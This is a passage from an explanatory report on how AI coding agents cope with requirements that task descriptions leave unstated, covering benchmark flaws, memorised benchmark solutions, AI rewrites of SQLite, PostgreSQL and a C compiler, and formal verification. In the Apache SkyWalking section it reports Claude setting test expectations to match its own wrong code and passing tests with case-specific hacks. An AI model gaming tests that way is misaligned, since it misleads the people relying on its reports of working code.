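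Newer benchmarks have the same problem to very different degrees. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, wrote a program that compares hidden tests with task descriptions and picks out every name, file path and fixed text that the tests depend on. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of 98 graded tasks had a test that depended on a name or path the agent could neither read nor infer. Build units (the pieces of a project that a compiler processes together) with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. A missing name could cause such a failure by itself, since the unit's tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases when Ding withheld a single hidden name from the correct solution.

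Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the agents, so a benchmark with this flaw can still show which model is better, even though its scores are too low. In four other benchmarks, the frequency of the flaw seemed to depend on how the task descriptions were written. It affected a third or more of the tasks described by release notes or language-model summaries, and almost none of those that somebody had screened or written to fit their tests.

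Units with a missing name still passed in about one run in five. Errors by Ding's program may explain some of these passes, since a check found that about one in ten of its positive classifications was wrong. In the other passing runs, the agents must have guessed or remembered the name.

### Recalling an unstated requirement

There is direct evidence that models can supply missing requirements from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on a 500-task benchmark. One of these tasks came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django's developers had "maybe" added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it was working on was a development version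 of 4.1. It then added the parameter. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes.

GPT-5.2 met a requirement missing from the task description here because it had learned of the requirement in training, from a public statement made elsewhere after the description was written. This is consistent with the accuracy limit in the first section, which concerns facts that a model has to work out from the text in front of it.

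OpenAI then tested how much of the benchmark itself models had memorized. It gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 produced the essential lines of the real fix from a fragment of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and solution from its ID number alone. These are some of the most striking examples, so they don't show how often such recall happens.

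Any such memory is a defect in a benchmark, although a model that has learned Django's release notes is a better assistant for a developer who uses Django. The `edit_only` case overstates this practical benefit because the benchmark uses an earlier version of the project, and the model has memorized what the developers did next. Someone who asks for a new feature today can't benefit in this way, because nobody has written its release notes yet. Knowledge of a project's past decisions is still useful if its developers discussed them in public.

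### Ambiguity that the repository resolves

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of memorisation and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. It later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then classed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the 731), while a separate group of engineers, five per task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

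To reach such a verdict, the auditors had to decide which omissions were unfair. The agents could read the repository and run its tests, so the auditors considered a task ambiguous but fair if nearby code or the project's conventions made the description's meaning clear. They considered it underspecified only if the tests enforced a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer. By this standard, a coding agent could fairly be expected to find the question template in the retrieval project from the previous section, which was in the code, but not the name `get_annotation`.

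The engineers and the agents agreed on the type of flaw in only 74% of cases, and the engineers called more tasks broken. The engineers formed their first opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution, whereas the agents searched the repository. Some requirements that look impossible to infer from the description may be easy to find in the code.

The scores suggest the same. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, yet the best model scored 80.3%, passing 587 tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks are sound, so this model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, but these number only about 30 by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. The model therefore passed at least 26 tasks with other flaws by the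 agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. It may have guessed or remembered what was missing, or inferred it from code that the auditors overlooked.

Broken tasks can't account for all of the rise from 23.3% either. Even if the best model passed every broken task and the earlier leader passed none, the best model would still have solved at least 168 more sound tasks.

### What maintainers reject

Human contributors face a higher standard than passing the tests, because a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a change into its code. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in March 2026. It asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without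 being told which patches came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with their predecessors, about what is good enough. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model as good as the original developers would score 100%. The models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test score with this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% were good enough to merge.

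The adjustment rests on only 47 patches, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end. The gap is clear in either case, but METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not properly solve the problem, or had bugs. These are mostly plain errors that the tests failed to catch.
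- **Breaking other code:** the patch solved the problem but damaged something else in the project. Here the model may well have broken an unwritten rule, but one that it could have discovered in the repository.
- **Code quality:** the code was verbose, for example, or didn't follow the project's standards.

Only part of the third group concerns project rules, and some of those rules are written down, so the study can't show how many patches failed because of unwritten ones. The results do suggest that missing information isn't the only cause. All the models received the same descriptions and repositories, but GPT-5 had considerably more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than Claude Opus 4. Some models must have been better at noticing a project's conventions or have written better code by default.

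The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after the first review. METR did not regard the gap as a fundamental limit and thought better prompts could probably solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing and found that the tests for many of them could reject a correct solution. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a patch worth merging for only one of the issues. Both findings can be true, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be bad, and METR was checking the quality of particular patches rather than the fairness of the tests.

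### What developers said about undocumented knowledge

An earlier METR experiment is often cited as evidence that AI tools slow experienced programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which was mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

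The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the developers' explanations remain relevant. The developers said that the AI didn't use important tacit knowledge about the project, and that their own experience made it hard for AI to help them. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and listed this missing context among the five that probably contributed. They also found a larger slowdown on tasks the developers knew more about, as one would expect if the developers had knowledge the AI lacked. They describe this part of their analysis as speculative, and it rests largely on what the developers said.

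In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft employees use a coding agent on 33 open issues in projects they had worked on. The participants resolved about half of the issues. Those who worked step by step succeeded more often than those who gave the agent the whole issue at once. Working in steps gives a developer more chances to provide information the agent lacks. However, the participants chose their own approach, so differences between the issues may explain some of the difference in success.

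METR started a second trial in August 2025, and its results no longer point to a slowdown. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The true reduction is probably larger, since between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the improvement. The data also can't show whether the tools had become better at handling undocumented knowledge or just better at programming.

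### FrontierCode: maintainers write the grading criteria

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers created 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, leaving the agent to work out the rest from the codebase and a short set of guidelines.

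Each maintainer lists blockers, which are faults that would stop a merge, and less serious quality criteria. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it receives a weighted share of the available points. A language model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, to avoid failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream. The agent is supposed to use it for all warnings in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical, so no test of the program's behaviour would reveal a difference. But the maintainer treated this as a blocker, because if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

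It is debatable whether this rule was unwritten. According to the description, the agent had to put "all warning logs" into the new function, which a careful reader could take to include the second line. But the description didn't include the reason, which concerns a future change that only a maintainer is likely to think of.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from 27 October, introduces a harder version and gives results for both it and the previous one:

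| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 came out too late for this table, on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

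A patch with no blockers (faults that would stop a merge) can still lose points for style, so the share of such patches is at least as high as the score. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share is at least 45.5% on the new version. METR's 23% is only loosely comparable, because the tasks are different and FrontierCode's are harder, but the comparison suggests that models have become much better at meeting maintainers' standards.

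Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it ranks its own model, SWE-2, on the benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presented the model's 50.0% on version 1.1 as close to the best available. But SWE-2 is far behind the leaders on version 2.0, which makes it unlikely that Cognition designed the new version to favor its own model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the earlier version, Cognition gives a score of zero to runs in which an agent used the internet unfairly, for instance by consulting a page that contains the solution.

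Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers correctness conditions that the description doesn't state but that an agent can infer from it and the existing code. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the program and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The leading models lost about ten points between the versions, and Kimi K3 lost more than 26. Weaker models may be particularly bad at finding unstated requirements. But the new tasks also involve 67% more files and have 43% more blockers, so their size could account for much of the drop.

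Human developers miss such requirements too. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged, and Cognition says its reviews frequently found subtle edge cases in the merged code. One of its AI agents found a security hole in a project's own solution, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

### Asking a model what it assumed

FrontierCode rewards an agent for inferring the right requirement. When the repository doesn't show which requirement is right, the agent has to choose one, and a developer who knows the answer could correct a wrong choice if it were visible. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) has the model list its choices alongside the code.

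Wu calls an assumption implicit if the task description doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and an alternative would also satisfy the description but lead to meaningfully different code. In Wu's main example, a developer asks for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. The generated code is less than a dozen lines long and contains at least five implicit assumptions. It stores passwords using MD5, an outdated method that attackers can easily break. Its session tokens never expire, and it keeps sessions only in memory, so they disappear when the program restarts. The code would still pass a test that tries the right password and then a wrong one.

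AssumptionMiner gives a language model the description and the code and asks it to list every decision the description did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. The developer can then, for example, replace MD5 with a safer method, and the system rewrites only the code that depends on that choice.

To test the method, Wu used 180 short programming tasks with a reference list of 676 assumptions. The measure is the F₁ score, which combines precision (the share of the model's listed assumptions that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference list that the model found):

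F₁ = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The best combination of two open models had a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823, for an F₁ of 0.816. A simple program that looked for assumptions in code comments scored 0.225. However, the models' answers counted as matches if they named an assumption of the right category, such as "error handling", even if they meant a different decision. When the description of the decision also had to match, the score fell to 0.66. The stricter score matters more to a developer, because a warning about a different decision doesn't help them correct the one that needs changing.

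The models did worst on security and on persistence, meaning how a program stores its data. The best open model scored 0.533 on security, but the reference list contains only five assumptions about security and eight about persistence, too few to measure either reliably. The list as a whole is also somewhat doubtful, because GPT-4o produced it and human developers checked only the part covering 30 of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.806 on the stricter measure, but this may be only because its answers were compared with its own list. All the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may do considerably better.

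A better model would still miss some of the constraints described earlier if it used Wu's definition of a meaningful difference. Wu counts two versions of a program as meaningfully different only if they behave differently on at least one input. A save routine with `fsync` and one without it behave the same on every input until the power fails. From the list, a developer might learn which file format the model had chosen, but not that the file could be empty after a crash.

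## Rewriting SQLite and a C compiler: copying a system with and without a reference to test against

A programmer who asks a model for a new program has to find and correct the model's assumptions one at a time. If the new program replaces an old one, the programmer can check many of these assumptions by running the old program as a reference system. In 2026 AI agents wrote replacements for several large programs, including the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and a compiler that can build the Linux kernel. Some worked much better than others, partly because their developers compared different things with the original.

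Such a replacement has to do more than follow the documentation. According to Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any change, since even making a program faster changes its observable behaviour. As a rule of thumb, it means that a replacement can break a user's work by doing something the documentation doesn't forbid, or even by fixing a bug.

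SQLite, a small database engine that programs include as a library, has a well-known bug of this kind. The SQL standard forbids NULL, the marker for a missing value, in the primary key, which identifies each row of a table. Early versions of SQLite did not enforce this rule. According to SQLite's documentation, so many databases were in circulation by the time the developers discovered the bug that they decided to keep it. They do enforce the rule in a different kind of table, called WITHOUT ROWID. A replacement that followed the standard everywhere would reject data that existing SQLite databases may contain.

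### A lookup 20,171 times slower

In March 2026 an analyst tested a Rust version of SQLite that a language model had largely written. The Rust version passed its own tests but took 20,171 times as long as SQLite to look up rows by primary key.

SQLite identifies each row in an ordinary table by a number called the rowid and stores the rows in a B-tree, a branching structure sorted by that number. To find a row by its rowid, SQLite starts at the top of the tree, compares the rowid with the dividing values there, follows the matching branch, and repeats this until it reaches the row. Each comparison rules out about half of the remaining rows.

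Programmers rarely refer to the rowid by that name. They declare a column such as `id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY` and then search with `WHERE id = 5`. According to SQLite's documentation, a column declared this way becomes an alias for the rowid. SQLite's planner, which decides how to carry out a query, can therefore search the tree for 5. The planner in the rewrite did not treat the named column as the rowid, so the program checked every row in the table. Both methods return the same row, so a test that checks only the result passes either way.

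The cost of this grows quickly with the size of the table. A tree search takes about log₂ *n* comparisons in a table of *n* rows, and a full scan takes *n*:

| Rows in the table | One lookup, tree | One lookup, scan | Every row once, tree | Every row once, scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 100 | 700 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 20 million | 1 trillion |

At a billion comparisons per second, looking up each of the million rows once would take 0.02 seconds with the tree and about 17 minutes with the scan.

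With 100 rows, though, the scan makes only about 14 times as many comparisons as the tree search. The table would need about 370,000 rows for the scan alone to explain a slowdown by a factor of 20,171. With only 100 rows, something else would have to make each lookup another 1,400 times slower, perhaps preparation work that the program repeats for every query.

The 20,171 figure comes from one analyst's benchmark of one version of the program, so we can infer little from it about how slow AI-written databases are in general. The missing link between `id` and the rowid is firmer evidence because it is a specific fault that anyone with the code can look for.

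The program was probably FrankenSQLite, judging by the names of its components. In March 2026, FrankenSQLite's README described a B-tree component that finds a key with the kind of search the planner failed to use. The component had extensive tests, but according to the README, the version people could run did not yet use it by default and kept its tables in a simpler store in memory. If this was the program the analyst tested, the developers had a well-tested fast search that ordinary queries did not use.

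Development has continued since then. FrankenSQLite's *fsqlite 0.4.4* documents a version available by September. Its opening example creates a table with an `id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY`, looks up a row by its `id` and checks that the name is Alice. That check would also pass if the lookup scanned the whole table. The documentation gives no lookup times, so it is unclear whether the fault remains.

The rule about primary keys is in SQLite's public documentation, so lack of information can't explain the fault. The unstated requirement was that a lookup should be fast, which a database user would take for granted and the program's tests evidently did not check.

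### Comparing answers and comparing speed

FrankenSQLite's README also lists a test program that compares its results with those of the original SQLite. So the analysed rewrite probably did have a reference system, which its developers used to check its answers but apparently not its speed.

A more basic mistake appeared in a project with no such comparison. *building sqlite with a small swarm* describes how Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote a SQLite-like engine of about 19,000 lines. The engine passed all 282 of its tests, but AI had written those too. The person running the project did not try SQLite's official test suite, because the engine would certainly have failed it. A reader then pointed out that the engine joined NULL and the text "hello" into "NULLhello", although in SQL joining a missing value to anything gives NULL. Typing the same query into SQLite would have revealed the mistake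 in seconds. Tests written by the same models are less likely to reveal it, because a model that gets a rule wrong in the program can get it wrong in the test too.

Differential tests for graphitesql, another Rust version of SQLite, run more than 1,600 queries through both graphitesql and the real SQLite and compare the results. Jiang and colleagues applied the same method to single functions inside a repository. The graphitesql tests also have SQLite open the databases that graphitesql creates and check them for damage. This check matters because a program can return correct answers from a file that no other program can read.

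The same approach works for speed if somebody measures it. The developers of SQLRite, another engine in Rust, time it against SQLite on a fixed set of tasks. They found that some operations took several million times as long as in SQLite, a far larger gap than in the primary-key case, and added the causes to their list of things to fix. It is unclear how much of graphitesql or SQLRite was written by AI, but the comparison would work the same way whoever wrote the code.

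### GCC as the reference for a new compiler

The most elaborate use of a reference system was in an Anthropic project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Working without internet access, the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000.

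Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because agents that work without supervision will solve the wrong problem if doing so passes the tests. At first each agent picked a failing test from existing compiler test suites, claimed it by writing a file to a shared folder, and worked on it alone. When about 99% of the tests passed, the agents moved on to compiling real programs, such as SQLite and Redis, one per agent.

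This division of labour stopped working with the Linux kernel, which is a single program. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Even an agent working alone would have struggled, because when a kernel fails to start, it is hard to tell which of its many source files the compiler translated wrongly.

The solution was to use GCC, an established compiler that builds Linux correctly. C compilers translate each source file separately, so a kernel can combine files from two compilers. The procedure had three steps:

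1. Compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. Test the resulting kernel. If it works, the fault is not in the files that the new compiler translated.
3. If it fails, compile some of those files with GCC instead and test again, until only the faulty ones remain.

If the new compiler had translated 64 files and exactly one was faulty, halving the group each time would find it in six rounds. Each agent started with a different random selection, so they found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

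Halving can miss faults that involve two files. Suppose the kernel fails only when the new compiler compiles both file A and file B. If the two files end up in different halves, the kernel works whichever half the new compiler handles, because GCC compiles the other. Even after the new compiler could handle every file individually, Carlini's project still needed delta debugging, a more systematic search through combinations of files, to find such pairs.

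This procedure checks whether the finished kernels work, not whether their machine code matches, since two correct compilers normally produce different instructions for the same source. The result depends on what the test makes the kernel do. If the new compiler had mistranslated the code that handles a rare disk error, the kernel could still start normally.

The finished compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, although on x86 it needs GCC for one part. It also compiles PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. This suggests that large programs depend on many things that compiler test suites don't cover.

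The compiler had serious shortcomings. It could not build every project. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's versions in the demonstration. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC with all optimisations off, although one agent had the job of making the output efficient. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini concluded that the compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

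### The 32 KB limit

The agents could not compile the code that runs first in x86 Linux. An x86 processor can start in a 16-bit mode that dates from the 1970s, and Linux's startup code for this mode must fit into 32 KB.

Claude's compiler could produce correct 16-bit code by adding prefix bytes to instructions designed for 32-bit mode, but the code was more than 60 KB. The agents couldn't find a way to make it small enough, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. Carlini describes this as cheating. Claude's compiler doesn't need GCC's help with this on ARM or RISC-V.

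The size limit comes from the environment rather than the C language, so a compiler could follow the language standard exactly and still be unable to build Linux for a PC. Linux enforces the limit, so agents discover it when they try to build the kernel, even if nobody has mentioned it. SQLite's interface doesn't enforce a maximum lookup time, and the slow search in the rewritten database went unnoticed until somebody measured it.

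The agents knew the limit but could not meet it. More documentation would probably not have helped, because they lacked a good way to generate compact 16-bit code. Because of the workaround, anyone who uses the compiler to build Linux for a PC also has to know that GCC must be installed, even though Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies.

### Two attempts at PostgreSQL

*Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* (Feng, 2026) describes two attempts by Michael Malis to produce a Rust version of PostgreSQL called pgrust. Malis had run very large PostgreSQL installations and knew the program's internals well.

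In April 2026, Malis had OpenAI's Codex write the database from scratch. After two weeks, the code was 250,000 lines long and passed about a third of PostgreSQL's regression tests, which check that existing features and past bug fixes still work. With a dozen to twenty agents working in parallel, the share rose to 67% by late April. Malis announced 96% in early May but abandoned this version in June.

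The second attempt started from PostgreSQL's source code, which a tool called c2rust translated mechanically from C into Rust. The result could already run the core regression tests. Claude then rewrote and checked most of the translated code in about a thousand pieces. After 13 days Malis had 2.4 million lines of Rust. This version passes all 46,066 queries in the core tests and can open an existing PostgreSQL data directory, but it isn't ready for production use, according to its README.

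Feng concludes that the first version discarded thirty years of accumulated behaviour and the second imported it. The evidence suggests this, but less clearly than Feng implies. The first version was built against the same tests and passed 96% of them shortly before Malis changed methods, so it might have passed the rest with more time. The two attempts also used different models. Feng's product, Pigsty, is built around PostgreSQL, which may make Feng more sceptical of a replacement.

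Translation could still make a difference, as with PostgreSQL's rule of stopping when `fsync` fails. A mechanical translation copies that rule even if nobody involved knows the reason for it. An agent that writes the database from scratch has to know the rule already, because the regression tests run with `fsync` switched off, as is normal for such tests, and won't reveal it. For the same reason, the tests would still pass if Claude had dropped the rule while tidying up the translated code.

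The tests are also unlikely to catch faults that appear only when two users change the same data at the same time. PostgreSQL's own test program runs around twenty sessions at once, but pgrust's public version runs about 230 test files one after another. A separate suite tests such conflicts, and pgrust's developers claim that pgrust passes it, but their standard test command doesn't include it. Feng had Claude compare 18 of the test files with PostgreSQL's originals, and all were identical.

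The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, translated their own code in a similar way. About 50 Claude Code workflows converted it file by file from Zig to Rust in 11 days, at an estimated cost of $165,000. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the team could run them unchanged on the new version. The translation still caused 19 regressions, or failures in things that had worked before. The team that fixed them had written the original program and had users who could test the new one on real problems. Malis has PostgreSQL's code and tests but not its reviewers or users.

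### How much agreement can prove

We can estimate how much a clean comparison tells us. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the queries users send would give a different result in the new database. If testers pick *n* of these queries at random, the chance that none of them reveals a difference is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The chance of finding no differences in *n* random queries falls below 5% once the fraction of queries that differ, *f*, is larger than about 3/*n*. If 46,066 random queries showed no differences, it would be unlikely that more than about one query in 15,000 gives a different result. A server that handles a million queries a day could still return up to about 65 results that differ from the reference.

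The real tests provide no such guarantee because they aren't a random sample. PostgreSQL's developers wrote them to check particular features and old bugs, so they probably cover unusual cases better than a random sample would, but cover everyday use less evenly. The agents also worked on pgrust until these queries passed, so queries not used during development would be a fairer test.

A working reference system makes new test queries easy to write, since anyone can run a query in both databases and compare the results. SQLite's code is in the public domain, but its developers sell one of their most thorough test suites, and they estimate that their test code is roughly 600 times the size of the library. Someone rewriting SQLite without that suite can still get the correct answer to any query by running it in SQLite, but they won't have the developers' knowledge of which queries are most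 likely to cause trouble.

Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games often use a much stricter comparison, called matching decompilation. They write source code for a function, compile it with the compiler that the original developers used, and compare the result with the game byte by byte. If the whole program matches, it behaves like the original on every input, including those nobody has tried, and runs at the same speed on the same machine. The method also suits automation, because the comparison shows whether each function matches and, if not, where it differs.

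However, matching bytes only works for an exact copy. A Rust version of PostgreSQL has different machine code from the C version even if both are correct, and Malis wants to change how the database works internally. Matching also doesn't recover the original comments, so the hobbyists may have an exact copy of a check without knowing why the game needs it.

### Deciding which differences matter

A comparison can find a difference between two programs, but somebody still has to decide whether the difference is a fault. For example, Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* describes how a maintainer of the open-source software-monitoring platform replaced the engines that run its scripts. Working mainly with Claude Code, the maintainer changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks, a job that would normally have taken an estimated five to eight months.

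Before any agent wrote code, the maintainer decided what could change. The script syntax, the configuration keys and the names and tags of all measurements had to stay identical to the byte, because hundreds of installations had dashboards, alerts and scripts that used them. The internals could change completely. The new queue system, for example, cut the number of threads from 36 to 15. An administrator could observe that change as easily as a renamed measurement, but the maintainer wanted fewer threads and knew that renaming measurements would break people's alerts. The old program contains both the thread count and the names, but nothing in it shows which of them users depend on.

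Within those boundaries, the maintainer used the old engine as a reference, running more than 1,290 expressions from production scripts through both engines and requiring identical results. In ordinary tests, Claude sometimes wrote wrong code and then set the expected value to match it. Codex caught several such cases when it reviewed the tests. When the old engine supplies the expected value, the agent's misunderstanding can't affect it unless the agent changes the comparison itself.

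Claude also sometimes passed the tests with a hack that worked only for the cases they contained. Testing more expressions makes such hacks less likely to pass, but two engines can produce the same results on every expression tested even if one has code that no maintainer could extend. The maintainer therefore also reviewed how the new code worked. Apache SkyWalking's account comes from the maintainer, and reports from users who upgraded would be better evidence that the list of protected behaviours was complete.

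PostgreSQL would need a much longer list. Hundreds of extensions written in C call functions and use data structures inside the server, even though PostgreSQL's developers don't promise to keep these stable between major versions. Hyrum's law predicts this kind of dependence. Feng puts the number of extensions in practical use at more than 500. Malis's version passes all 46,066 queries without supporting existing extensions, though it has its own copies of twelve add-on modules.

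Feng suggests that pgrust may be most useful when it fails under a real workload that PostgreSQL handles correctly, because the failure points to a rule that PostgreSQL's tests don't cover. PostgreSQL's developers can then add a test for it. Feng also suggests having AI search decades of PostgreSQL mailing-list discussions for old failures, especially those that depended on timing, and turn them into tests. Lin and colleagues extracted rules for kernel reviewers from the same kind of record, but a test has the advantage that PostgreSQL's developers can run it on PostgreSQL first to check whether the supposed rule is true.

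## Formal proofs: what verified software still assumes

Formal verification can cover every input, whereas running two programs side by side tests only the inputs that somebody tries. People or AI agents write a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property under stated assumptions, and a proof checker, a separate program such as Rocq or Lean, confirms each step. If the checker accepts the proof, no input can violate the property as long as the assumptions are true. The proof does not establish these assumptions, most of which belong to K, the first section's term for facts about the environment.

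### A valid proof and a crashed server

Suppose a company proves that its database server answers every request correctly. The proof covers the code that processes requests, and it assumes that a short, unverified routine passes each request to that code whole. The routine reads each request from the network with a single call to `recv`, an operating-system function. TCP, the protocol that carries the data, delivers a stream of bytes with no marks between requests. One call usually returns all of a short request, but it may return only part of a long one. The routine then passes on the incomplete request, and the server crashes when it tries to decode it. The proof is still valid, because it established only that the answers are correct if the processing code receives whole requests.

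In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that Verdi, a verified system that keeps copies of the same data on several servers, could try to process a request before all of it had arrived. The repair is to store the parts that have arrived until the request is complete.

### Sixteen bugs, none in the protocols

The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in Verdi and two other verified research prototypes, IronFleet and Chapar. All three implement protocols that keep several servers consistent with each other, which programmers find notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

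| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi's `recv` fault |
| Specification | 2 | A check in Chapar that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool could pass an incorrect program if a signal from the operating system interrupted it |

The team looked for bugs in the protocols but found none. Mature systems without proofs have many known protocol bugs, so the proofs had evidently prevented them here. The sample is small, and the team concentrated on source code and specifications, so the proportions might differ elsewhere.

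Some of the 11 connection bugs closely resemble the file-saving problem. Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost both. Another bug came from an undocumented constraint in the OCaml language. When Chapar tried to send a message that was too large, a standard OCaml function kept the first part in memory and could attach it to a later message. A server could then store a command that no client had sent. OCaml's developers confirmed the problem when the team reported it.

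One crash happened inside code generated from the verified part. A Verdi function lists the log entries that a lagging server has missed. It calls itself once per entry, and each call uses some of the program's limited stack memory. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack and crashed the server that was helping the lagging one catch up. The proof covered the list the function returns but not the memory it uses.

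IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no connection bugs, which suggests that extending proofs to more of the system helps. However, its specification omitted one of the server's features. Clients resend a request when they suspect it was lost, and the server recognised such duplicates and carried out the request only once. The team switched off this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Until then, the developers knew the rule and the code followed it, but a user who relied on the specification would not have found it.

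### The assumptions behind seL4

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel and one of the best-known verified programs, publish a list of what their proofs assume:

- The hardware works as specified.
- The kernel's hand-written assembly code is correct.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its stored address translations.
- The code that starts the kernel is correct.
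- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor either have this ability switched off or are trustworthy.

The security proofs also require particular system configurations, and they don't rule out timing leaks, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes. The original proof about seL4's C code assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers have since extended the proof to the machine code for some processors, so on those processors users no longer have to trust the compiler.

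Each item gives an engineer who builds a product on seL4 something to check. If a faulty driver makes a network card overwrite the kernel's memory, seL4 can fail even though its proofs are correct. The engineer has a written warning about this, but Verdi's users had none about its stack.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

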